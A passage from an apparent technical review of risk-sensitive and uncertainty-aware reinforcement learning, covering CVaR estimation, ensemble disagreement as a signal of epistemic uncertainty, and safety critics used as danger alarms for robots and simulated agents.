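| 4 | 9% | 5.6 | −78 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 4.5 or less | −100 |

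Each of the first five disasters lowers the estimated mean by 1.1 and the estimated CVaR by 22, because the CVaR depends on only five of the 100 trips. The estimated CVaR has a 40% chance of being too high, and the route has a 13% chance of looking perfectly safe.

A larger α makes the estimate steadier but averages the disasters with more ordinary trips. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking robots at several levels of CVaR and tested them with random disturbances to their movements. Their critic represented each distribution by 51 samples, so the worst 5% would have been only the lowest two. The most robust agent averaged over the worst 90% of outcomes on one robot and the worst half on another.

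Bellemare and colleagues and Dabney and colleagues both point out that even a perfectly learned distribution describes only aleatoric uncertainty, which leaves out much of the uncertainty in some applications. For example, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) argue in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that autonomous driving is nearly deterministic and that most of its uncertainty comes from a lack of information.

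### Why choosing by CVaR at each step can backfire

A state's mean return can be computed from the means of the states that follow it, but its CVaR can't be computed from their CVaRs. Suppose the robot gets a return of 10 on 95% of its trips and gets stuck in a flooded corridor on the other 5%. There it can wait for rescue, which gives a return of −50, or drive on, which gives −20 nine times in ten and −100 one time in ten.

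Once the robot is in the corridor, the 5% CVaR is −50 for waiting and −100 for driving on, so a robot that picks the action with the highest CVaR at each step will wait. But the flooded trips are exactly the worst 5% of all trips, so the CVaR of the whole trip is their average return. This is −50 if the robot waits and 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−100) = −28 if it drives on. The robot makes the worst 5% of trips worse by waiting, because it considers only the worst 5% of outcomes from the corridor, which are the worst 1 in 400 of all trips.

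The best action also depends on how the robot got there. If every trip led into the flooded corridor, waiting would give the higher CVaR for the whole trip too. An agent may therefore need to consider its history, whereas most reinforcement learning methods consider only the current state.

According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that several methods that choose actions by CVaR optimise neither the CVaR of the whole run nor a step-by-step version of it. They proposed a threshold that changes during the run. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they did not prove their method converges, and that the method computes the threshold from the learned distribution, which may be wrong.

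Rigter and colleagues built on another approach, which adds a changing risk level to the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) covers this family of methods. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) investigates why one of them failed and recommends training a separate policy for each desired level of risk.

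This is a problem for choosing actions and matters less for an alarm on a fixed policy. The critic can learn the distribution of returns in each state and compute the CVaR from it. If the robot always drives on, its CVaR is −28 at the start, then rises to 10 on a dry trip or falls to −100 in the flooded corridor. That drop would be a useful warning, but computing it requires the full distribution, because averaging the CVaRs of the two next states would give 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5 at the start instead of −28.

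### Worst-case soft actor-critic

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) limits the CVaR of an agent's costs, such as penalties for collisions. *GIN* (2022) explains that WCSAC's critic predicts the mean and variance of the total cost and treats the distribution as a bell curve. The CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations (2.06 for the worst 5%).

Failures often do not follow a bell curve. The risky route's returns have a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 15.4. A bell curve would put the 5% CVaR 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, at 7.8 − 2.06 × 15.4 = −24, but the true figure is −34. For the worst 1%, it gives −33 instead of −100. For the worst 10%, it is too pessimistic, at −19 instead of −12. These errors remain even if the critic has learned the mean and variance perfectly.

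A later version of WCSAC predicts quantiles instead. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC still adjusts its safety penalty according to the critic's estimate of risk. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent breaks the limit.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested the bell-curve version of WCSAC with a fixed penalty on four simulated movement tasks, with three training runs per task. After training, it measured the cost of 100 episodes and compared the average of the worst 10% with a limit of 25. WCSAC stayed within the limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Hopper or Walker2d. A competing method, OQ-SAC, stayed within it in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth reached 28.3. These results don't establish how accurately the critic predicted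 the tail, because an agent could stay within the limit if its critic greatly overestimated the cost.

Extreme caution did not help WCSAC in an older test either. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) used an almost risk-neutral setting for its comparison because that setting had given WCSAC its best results for both reward and cost.

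### RACER

Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. They used an ensemble of critics that predict distributions as C51 does, because a bell curve would miss rare crashes. RACER pools the critics' distributions and chooses actions by the CVaR of the worst 10% of the result. A crash that only one critic predicts still appears in the pooled tail.

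RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the critics become more confident that higher speeds are safe. Until then, it trains them to predict a wide spread of returns for actions beyond the limit, which lowers the CVaR of those actions. Like DOSER's low values, a low CVaR for such an action is therefore not independent evidence of danger.

On a real figure-eight course, RACER failed twice during training and ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) failed four times. Two of SAC's failures happened above 2 metres per second, but none of RACER's did. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. But six failures are weak evidence, because a split at least this favourable to RACER would occur about a third of the time if both methods were equally likely to fail.

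The simulated trials are more convincing. The table shows the average number of rollovers and the final speed in metres per second, over five training runs of 250,000 steps each.

| Method | Rollovers, flat ground | Speed, flat ground | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Speed, bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
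| RACER without changing speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |

Accounting for epistemic uncertainty reduced rollovers by about 40% on both types of ground. WCSAC's training was unstable, and it had more rollovers than SAC on bumpy ground.

Stachowicz and Levine also looked at the critics' predictions during a simulated rollover. When only one critic in the ensemble had predicted the rollover, the CVaR dropped sharply but the mean return stayed high. In another sequence, the critics detected a likely rollover early enough for the car to recover by steering in the direction of the roll. These two cases show that CVaR can warn of danger when the mean does not, but not how often it would raise false alarms.

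### Separating chance from ignorance

RACER's pooled CVaR can be low because the critics agree that an action is risky or because they disagree. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with a pair of networks, A and B, that each predict the same set of quantiles:

epistemic variance = ½ × average of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

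aleatoric variance = covariance of Aᵢ and Bᵢ across the quantiles

Real randomness spreads out both networks' quantiles in the same way, so it raises the covariance. In an unfamiliar state, a single network's quantiles may also be far apart because they are wrong. If the two networks' errors are independent, however, they do not raise the covariance on average. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) applies a similar idea to automated driving, with one estimate of uncertainty from the variance of the returns and another from the variance of the Q values.

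Clements and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with a cliff. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the goal, and on the ledge there is a 5% chance that wind will blow it off. The route along the ledge has a mean return of 4.8, and a safe detour always returns 4. Agents that maximised the mean took the ledge. Two other agents subtracted a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty, and both learned to take the detour. One estimated this uncertainty from the covariance, and the other from the spread of a single network's quantiles. The second agent overestimated the randomness, took longer to find the safe route and fell more often during training. The epistemic estimate measures uncertainty about the next training target, not about the whole return, so it may miss ignorance about what happens many steps later.

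*SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) combines the two uncertainties by applying CVaR twice. It computes the CVaR of each critic's distribution, then averages the worst fraction of these results. The table compares this composite risk with other summaries for two ensembles of five critics, using the worst 5% of outcomes and, for the composite, the worst 25% of critics.

| Summary | All five predict a 2% chance of disaster | One predicts 10%, the others 0% |
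|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| CVaR of the pooled distribution | −34 | −34 |
| Average of the five CVaRs | −34 | −12 |
| Composite risk | −34 | −78 |

The pooled CVaR, which RACER uses, is the same for both ensembles. The average of the CVaRs makes the disputed action look safer than the action with a known risk, while the composite makes it look more dangerous.

Eriksson and colleagues tested the composite in a simulated highway with five lanes and ten other vehicles. An agent with a single C51-style critic crashed 840 times on average over 20 runs. An ensemble of four critics reduced this to 617 when it used the mean, 646 when it used the average of the CVaRs, and 341 when it used the composite. Clements and colleagues' method, which had done well on the cliff, crashed 1,061 times. The composite agent also earned the highest average reward, so it did not avoid crashes by doing worse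 on its other goals.

SENTINEL gives less weight to critics that differ a lot from the rest, to protect the ensemble from outliers. This could be a disadvantage in an alarm, because in RACER's simulated rollover the outlier was the only critic that had predicted the danger.

Disagreement also misses a mistake that all the critics share. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and its training target to the epistemic uncertainty. This can expose a shared error if the data contradict it. But if 100 trips on the risky route have all gone well, the critics can agree on a return of 10 and the targets will be 10 too, so neither measure will reveal the error.

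## Disagreement between several value networks

Suppose a developer trains five critics on the same records with the same algorithm, varying only their random starting weights. Training pulls all five towards the same targets where records are plentiful, so their estimates there are close. In areas without records, each critic extrapolates from its own weights, and nothing corrects the differences. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets the critics in Bayesian terms, as approximate samples from the range of values that are plausible given the data.

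A lower confidence bound turns the spread into a cautious estimate:

lower bound = mean − β × standard deviation

A larger β makes the estimate more cautious. The table applies the formula with β = 2 to three places the delivery robot might reach.

| Place | Five estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, often visited | 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1, 12.2 | 12 | 0.14 | 11.7 | 12 |
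| Ledge, never visited | −20, 5, 10, 15, 40 | 10 | 19.2 | −28.5 | 8 |
| Top step, never visited | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10 | 0.14 | 9.7 | −100 |

An alarm with a threshold of 0 would flag the ledge, which is unfamiliar but harmless, and miss the top step, where the robot falls. Raising β does not help, because β would have to be about 780 before the top step's bound reached −100, and the junction's bound would then be −98.

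Critics can easily agree on a wrong value, because they have the same data, design and training method. In Adventure Seeker, for example, five networks with different starting weights might all extend the upward trend in value past the fatal edge.

The argument for ensembles is that such agreement is unusual. Upadhyay cites tests on ordinary prediction tasks in which networks disagreed much more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, where they disagreed little. Upadhyay calls disagreement a reliable proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

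### Making the networks differ

One way to make critics differ is to train each on a different random sample of the records. Statisticians call this the bootstrap, which is unrelated to bootstrapped training targets. Suppose the risky route, which earns 10 on a good trip and loses 100 on a bad one, has 100 recorded trips, one of them bad. Each critic gets 100 trips drawn at random from these, with repeats allowed. About 37% of the critics will get no bad trips and will estimate the route's value at 10. The rest will get at least one and give lower estimates. The standard deviation across all the critics' estimates will be about 1.1. If all 100 recorded trips were good, resampling would create no disagreement.

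*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to Atari games. The network had a shared trunk and ten separate output branches, each with its own targets. The agent picked one branch at random and followed it for a whole episode. This made it explore in a consistent direction, and it reached human scores about 30% faster than an ordinary agent.

The agent did about as well without resampling, when every branch trained on all the data, so Osband and colleagues relied on the random starting weights for diversity. They suggest that giving each branch its own training targets lets small initial differences grow, but warn that random weights will not always be enough.

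Disagreement within an ensemble has to be more reliable for an alarm than for exploration. An exploring agent benefits if even one member overrates an untried action, because the agent will then try it. If the members happen to agree about an unfamiliar state, the agent only takes longer to try it, but an alarm that depends on disagreement would miss any danger there.

If an agent has never received a reward, all the critics in its ensemble may learn to predict 0 everywhere, and so agree even about states the agent has never seen. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) addresses this problem by giving each critic a second network, called a prior function, whose random weights stay fixed. The critic's estimate is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts the first network so that the sum fits the data.

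Suppose three critics have data for a single state, whose value is 10, and the trained part of each learns only a constant. Their prior functions output 1, −2 and 0.5 in that state, so the constants become 9, 12 and 9.5, and all three estimate 10. In an unvisited state, the prior functions output −1, 3 and 0, so the estimates are 8, 15 and 9.5. Without prior functions, all three would have estimated 10 there too.

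For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure, with suitable noise added to the training data, draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. They also tested it on grids where only one sequence of moves, up to 60 long, earns a positive total reward. Only the ensemble with prior functions could solve the large grids. On a task where the agent must swing a pole upright, it was the only method tested that earned a positive return.

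Dropout, which takes less compute than training several networks, switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its output varies. With a fixed dropout rate, this variation stays the same if every record in the training data appears a thousand times instead of once, so it cannot distinguish a well-tested route from one that a driver tried once.

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that prior functions can greatly improve an ensemble's joint predictions for several inputs, and that resampling helps further if the signal-to-noise ratio varies across inputs. Neither technique determines how large the disagreement should be. If the prior functions vary by about 1, the critics will typically disagree by about 1 in an unvisited state, whether the robot could lose 1 or 100 there.

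### Carrying uncertainty back to earlier states

A warning on the ledge itself may come too late, so the critics need to disagree about the states that lead there. Suppose the previous state always leads to the ledge, with no reward and a discount of 0.99. If each critic trains on its own estimate for the ledge, the five estimates for the previous state become 0.99 times −20, 5, 10, 15 and 40, with a standard deviation of 19. If all five train on the average of their ledge estimates, they all learn 9.9 for the previous state and no longer disagree about it.

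Osband and colleagues found a similar error in several methods that train one network to output a distribution of values. These methods treat the estimate and its target as independent, so the best fit is a single number with no uncertainty, however uncertain the target is.

Many ensemble methods train their critics towards a shared target that is already pessimistic. Clipped double Q-learning, for example, uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe SAC-N, which uses the lowest of N estimates and often needs many critics. They note that training towards a common target can make the critics' estimates collapse to a single value unless something prevents it, such as stopping early or adding a prior.

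If the five critics share a target of the mean minus one standard deviation, they all learn a value of 0.99 × (10 − 19.2) = −9.1 for the state before the ledge. Because their values agree, an alarm triggered by disagreement could not go off there, although one triggered by low values still could.

### How a shared penalty can become a bonus

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that a shared pessimistic target can also raise value estimates. They compared two ways of training an ensemble. With independent targets, critic number i trains on

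r + γ·Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. With shared targets, every critic trains on

r + γ·(mean of Q(s′, a′) − standard deviation of Q(s′, a′))

Both versions then take the mean minus the standard deviation as the final estimate. The independent version applies pessimism only in this final estimate, while the shared version also applies it in every round of training.

A straight line is enough to show the problem. Suppose each critic fits a line through two recorded moves, at positions 1 and 2, and extends it to an unrecorded move at position 3. The line's height at 3 is twice its height at 2 minus its height at 1. Now suppose disagreement about what comes next lowers the shared target by 5 at position 1 and by 1 at position 2. The estimate at position 3 changes by

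2 × (−1) − (−5) = +3

The penalties have tilted the line upwards. All the critics fit the same line to the same two targets, so their standard deviation at position 3 is 0 and nothing cancels the bonus.

With independent targets, the critics fit different lines. If their errors are independent, with standard deviations of 5 and 1, the standard deviation at position 3 is √(2² × 1² + 5²) = 5.4, and the final estimate is 5.4 below the mean.

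Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the general result for extremely wide neural networks, whose training can be described exactly. With independent targets, the errors add up over the steps, and the method then takes the standard deviation of the total, which cannot be negative. With shared targets, the method takes a standard deviation at each step and then adds these up, using weights that depend on how similarly the network treats different states and actions. Some weights can be negative, as in the example, so the total penalty can be negative too.

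They then checked whether this happens in randomly generated problems. Each problem had five episodes of five steps, 30 numbers each to describe the state and the action, a discount of 0.5 and linear critics. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which training could diverge. In 221 of the rest, the penalty had become a bonus for at least one of the 25 next states in the data. That is at least 22% of the runs they kept, but the share of individual estimates with a bonus could be much smaller. The states and rewards were random noise, so the figure does not show how often the problem occurs in real tasks.

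Benchmark results suggest that the choice of target matters in practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues built MSG, an offline method that trains its critics on independent targets and chooses actions by the lower bound of the critics' estimates. They set β to 4 or 8 on the hardest tasks, which were mazes where a simulated four-legged robot must combine parts of recorded routes to reach a goal. The table shows the scores, where 100 means reaching the goal every time.

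| Maze and data | CQL | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics, although their code differed by only two lines. On simpler walking tasks with 4 critics, sharing the lowest estimate worked as well as independent targets, but sharing the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than using a single critic. With 64 critics, sharing the lowest estimate did much worse than with 4 on 7 of 12 datasets.

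Training 64 independent critics as separate networks was about a ninth as fast as training one. Networks with a shared trunk and 64 branches were nearly as fast as one, but they and two other designs meant to reduce computation were unreliable on the mazes.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles sometimes needed a CQL-style penalty on unrecorded actions when the data came only from experts or when small deviations had large consequences, as with a hopping robot. They think an ensemble cannot predict the results of poor actions if the data contain none. Designers who want warnings of danger often have only such data. The benchmark also measures only the robot's performance, after β and the extra penalty have been tuned for each task, so a high score does not show that the critics disagreed before failures.

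### Familiar and unfamiliar states

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, tested whether critics disagree more in unfamiliar states. They froze a partly trained policy for the pole-swinging task and trained only the critics, which had prior functions, for two million steps. They varied the pole's speed, from speeds common under this policy to speeds it hardly ever reached, and compared the value estimates with the average return of 16 simulated runs. With standard bootstrapped targets, the critics disagreed by nearly the same amount in familiar and unfamiliar states, and their value estimates were slightly too high.

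The prior function causes the trouble, because it also appears in the training target. If f is the trained part of a critic and p its prior function, f has to learn from the target

r + γ·p(s′, a′) − p(s, a) + γ·f(s′, a′)

The two p terms act as a random extra reward, different for each critic. If f learned perfectly, these rewards would add up to −p(s, a) over the rest of the run and cancel the prior exactly. In practice f fits them imperfectly, and bootstrapping carries the errors to other states, including familiar ones.

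Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore split the critic's trained part into three networks. The first learns the value from the rewards alone. The second learns to cancel the prior function in states and actions that appear in the data, and the third passes whatever remains of the prior function back to earlier states. Uncertainty then fell in familiar states and stayed high in unfamiliar ones. It should also rise in a familiar state that leads to an unfamiliar one, which could give useful early warning.

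Value estimates were poor in parts of the unfamiliar region both with and without the repair. On a simulated running robot, the repair improved both uncertainty measures only when the prior functions were smooth enough. The finding of nearly uniform uncertainty comes from critics with prior functions and a fixed policy, so it may not hold for critics without prior functions.

In a simpler experiment that did include a plain ensemble, Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained networks to fit a curve from a few clusters of points. The networks in the plain ensemble came to agree in the gaps between clusters, even though their predictions there were wrong. The same happened in an ensemble that used ordinary random networks as prior functions, because those functions were almost straight lines. A straight line that cancels such a prior at two clusters also cancels it everywhere between them, so no disagreement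 remains. Prior functions made of random waves are harder to cancel in the gaps, and the ensemble that used them became more uncertain farther from the data.

On eight standard prediction datasets, the wavy prior functions were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs but not at ranking errors by size. The table shows averages over the datasets. AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones that the model predicted badly.

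| Ensemble | AUROC | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random prior functions | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Wavy random prior functions | 0.844 | 0.176 |

An overseer may therefore need one ensemble to detect new states and another to judge how wrong their value estimates are. The tasks were ordinary prediction tasks, without the bootstrapped targets that caused the problem with the pole.

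### Ranking the errors of world models

Disagreement is also a common measure of uncertainty in world models, which predict how actions will change the agent's situation. Upadhyay describes one method that subtracts the models' disagreement from the reward and another that heavily penalises entering states where the models disagree too much.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured how well disagreement between networks ranks their prediction errors. Five networks learned to predict the future of a simulated running robot from images. They shared a fixed image encoder but started from different random weights. When the robot followed a policy trained for the task, the networks usually disagreed more where their predictions were worse (rank correlation 0.678). When the robot acted at random, the correlation was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero.

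A further test varied the starting situation and the planned actions separately. The ranking became less accurate as either moved away from the training data. The networks may have disagreed strongly throughout, even if the correlation was near zero. An alarm based on their disagreement would then correctly flag the situation as unfamiliar but could not pick out the worst predictions.

Vakalis also found that disagreement correlated with error much more strongly than distance from the training data did in two other families of world models. With three separately trained runs per family, and tests that included both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, the correlations were 0.776 and 0.417 for disagreement, compared with 0.521 and 0.140 for distance. A fixed average of the two signals had slightly improved the ranking for the original five networks but made it slightly worse in both new families.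 Developers who add a detector of unfamiliar states should therefore test the combination again on each new type of model.

These correlations concern predicted image features and the robot's motion, not value estimates or crashes. They cover one simulated robot and short-horizon predictions. Vakalis also cites 2026 work by Berger and colleagues on imagined futures, where disagreement can shrink while the physical error grows. An alarm based on disagreement would then be less likely to go off as the predictions got worse.

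### Starting weights and training time

Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement depends on how developers train the networks, not on how much remains unknown. The paper argues this separately for two kinds of training.

Value networks that train on many versions of a problem learn the best prediction for the whole collection. Suppose a robot trains in thousands of buildings. The floor behind a certain door holds 90% of the time in half of the buildings and 10% of the time in the other half, and nothing outside the door shows which kind of building the robot is in. The best prediction is a 50% chance that the floor holds. Every well-trained network will output that prediction, so the networks will agree perfectly even though a single look behind the door would reveal a lot.

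Young simulated an equivalent problem with ensembles of eight small networks. The true epistemic uncertainty, in the units of information theory, was 0.368 throughout. The ensembles' estimate of it fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. Further training improved the predictions and removed almost all the disagreement between the networks. The prediction is still useful here, because an alarm based on the estimated chance of failure would go off at 50%.

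The second part covers linear models with more adjustable weights than data points, where many settings fit the data perfectly. Training changes only the combinations of weights that the data constrain and leaves the rest as they started. The variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input x is therefore

α² × (squared length of the part of x that the data do not cover)

Here α is the scale of the random starting weights. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with scale τ, replacing α² with τ² in the formula gives the correct Bayesian variance. Doubling α doubles the standard deviation of the predictions, even though the developer has learned nothing new. In Young's simulations, with 60 weights and 20 data points, the measured variance typically differed from the formula by about 2%.

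Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure in both cases. For the linear case, this conclusion is too strong if the ensemble's variance is used as an alarm. That variance differs from the correct variance only by the constant factor (α/τ)², so both rank all inputs in the same order. A developer who knew the outcomes in some unfamiliar states could use them to correct the scale. This also fits the proof by Osband and colleagues that the ensemble is exactly right if its random functions come from the correct prior distribution.

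The collapse in the first case is more serious because rescaling cannot restore a signal that has fallen to zero everywhere. Ordinary critics usually fall between these two cases. Young did not test bootstrapped value learning.

### Disagreement that more of the same data cannot remove

Critics may keep disagreeing about dangerous states no matter how much data the developer adds. Chenreddy and Delage give the example of a machine that wears out in ten stages. A cautious operator replaces it early, so the operator's records, however many there are, contain nothing about the late stages, where the machine may fail.

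Young distinguishes this uncertainty from the kind that more of the same data would remove. If a share η of the data comes from the missing region, the developer needs on the order of 1/η records to reduce the uncertainty noticeably. If one record in 100,000 is late-stage, that means around 100,000 records. Deliberately running a few machines to failure on a test bench would provide the same information much faster.

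Until someone does that, high disagreement about a late stage shows only that nobody knows what happens there. Some robot safety filters nevertheless use ensembles to detect unfamiliar situations. Experiments in the video game CoinRun have directly tested whether disagreement between value networks predicts catastrophes.

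## Value functions trained to predict harm

When a critic predicts reward, gains can offset harm. The delivery robot falls on 5% of its trips across the wet floor, and a crossing has a value of 14. If the designers raise the reward for a delivery from 20 to 200, the value rises to 185, although the robot is just as likely to fall. A safety critic predicts only the harm, so its correct output is a 5% chance of a fall in both cases.

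A separate critic also lets designers set a maximum risk of falling instead of deciding how many deliveries would make up for a fall. Its estimates may carry over to new tasks, because the stairwell is dangerous whatever the robot is carrying.

### Learning the chance of failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) on this idea. The designer supplies only a test that recognises a failure once it has happened, such as a robot lying on its side. The critic learns which situations lead there from its own Bellman equation:

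Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, and otherwise γ × average of Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. A run ends when the agent fails, so it contains at most one failure. With γ = 1, Q would therefore be the probability that the agent ever fails. A smaller γ weights a failure T steps away by γᵀ.

At γ = 0.9, a fall that is certain to happen in 15 steps gets an estimate of 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21. A 23% chance of falling on the next step gets the same estimate, although the two call for different responses. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shrinkage for reaching a goal safely, where the value can be small even if success is very likely. Their method compensates using the average of γᵀ over successful runs. The same arithmetic applies to failures, but estimating that average would require many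 recorded failures.

SQRL trains in two phases. During pre-training, the robot practises an easier task where failures do little damage, for example in a simulator or at low speed. During fine-tuning, it learns the real task. The policy proposes several actions, the critic estimates the risk of each, and the robot takes one whose risk is not above a threshold. If there are none, it takes the least risky one. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the run.

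The risk of an action depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. If the critic learned from all of the agent's early, clumsy experience, it would rate even a careful step near stairs as dangerous, because a clumsy step often followed. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already screening the agent's actions. This makes its estimates less pessimistic, but they apply only while the screening stays on. If someone switches the screening off and keeps the critic as an alarm, it will probably underestimate the risk.

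Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and a robot trained without the critic fell about three times as often. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell 1% of the time. It walked around the pits with a risk threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. In the third task, a robot hand turned a cube. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any competing method, but an agent without the critic did the task better.

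These results show that the screening prevented failures, but not how many of the rejected actions would have caused one. An overseer would need to know that number before relying on the critic as an alarm.

Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that every policy the agent tries during fine-tuning keeps its discounted risk below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets later, and that every state short of failure has a safe action. It therefore does not apply to a robot already tipping over the top step, or to one on a ledge it never visited in pre-training. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of unfamiliar inputs to the critic for future work.

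### Taking over, and erring towards caution

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses a similar critic to decide which of two policies controls the agent. When the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the second policy takes over and acts only to reduce the risk. The paper tests the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation, such as a collision, as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as many on the real arm, with three training runs per method.

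Most of the competing methods used a safety critic with the same pre-training, so Recovery RL's advantage came mainly from how it responded to the critic's warnings.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations occurred. In most tasks, it was already the recovery policy, so the critic had predicted the danger but the recovery policy had failed to avert it. They suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor instead. This result is some of the most direct evidence that a safety critic can work as an alarm, but the warning may have come only a step before the collision, too late for a person to do any better. A low threshold can also keep the recovery policy in control so often that it would be in control during most violations even if the critic were poor.

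A higher discount factor γ made the estimated risk rise more gradually as the agent approached an obstacle, leaving more time to react. When γ was too high, the estimated risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe places became hard to tell apart.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the chance of failure. They took conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the value estimates of actions the policy favours, and reversed the sign of its extra term. For a table of estimates, the CQL formula then becomes

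Q(s, a) = target + α × (π(a) / share(a) − 1)

where π(a) is how often the policy now takes the action and share(a) is how often it appears in the stored experience of that state. Suppose α is 0.05 and the robot takes the shortcut half the time, but the shortcut makes up only 10% of its stored choices. Training then adds 0.05 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.2 to the shortcut's estimated risk. As with CQL, this caution responds to changes in behaviour, whether or not they are dangerous. It disappears once the stored experience matches the new habit, so it tells an overseer little about a robot that has settled into a dangerous routine.

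On simulated tasks including navigation, pushing a block and walking, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. One of those earlier methods, which used an ensemble of critics to estimate uncertainty, also came close to zero failures eventually, but took longer.

Even when they set the permitted failure rate to zero, Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few failures early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. They point out that an agent must fail a few times if it learns only by acting and gets no signal except a marker for failure.

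### Why estimated costs are too low

Taking the highest of several noisy value estimates gives a result that is too high on average. A policy that minimises estimated cost tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates, so its cost estimates are too low. If four actions each have a true cost of 10 and the estimates have independent errors spread evenly between -1 and 1, the lowest estimate averages 9.4. Both biases make a state look better than it is, so training a critic on harm instead of reward does not remove the optimism.

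Gao and colleagues argue that the bias arises particularly when the agent exceeds its cost limit, because the algorithm then updates the policy to reduce the estimated cost. If so, the critic is most misleading while the agent is behaving unsafely.

Gao and colleagues tested the critics that estimate future cost in two standard methods, comparing each critic's estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits how far the policy can move in each update, while PID Lagrangian keeps adjusting the weight on cost in response to the cost the policy incurs. During training, both critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in all the environments shown.

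Minimisation may not be the only cause of underestimation. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes a large bias in cost estimates on navigation tasks to the rarity of costs there. A critic whose estimates start near zero and that seldom receives a cost would also underestimate costs, even if the policy were not trained to minimise those estimates.

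One remedy for underestimating harm is to train two safety critics and use the higher estimate, as Recovery RL does. This mirrors clipped double Q-learning. Gao and colleagues found that their own method, MICE, corrected the underestimation more accurately than a cost critic of this type.

MICE stores recent states in which the agent incurred a cost. It then adds an extra cost to any new state that resembles them:

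extra cost = √(sum of K over the 10 nearest stored states), with K = 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

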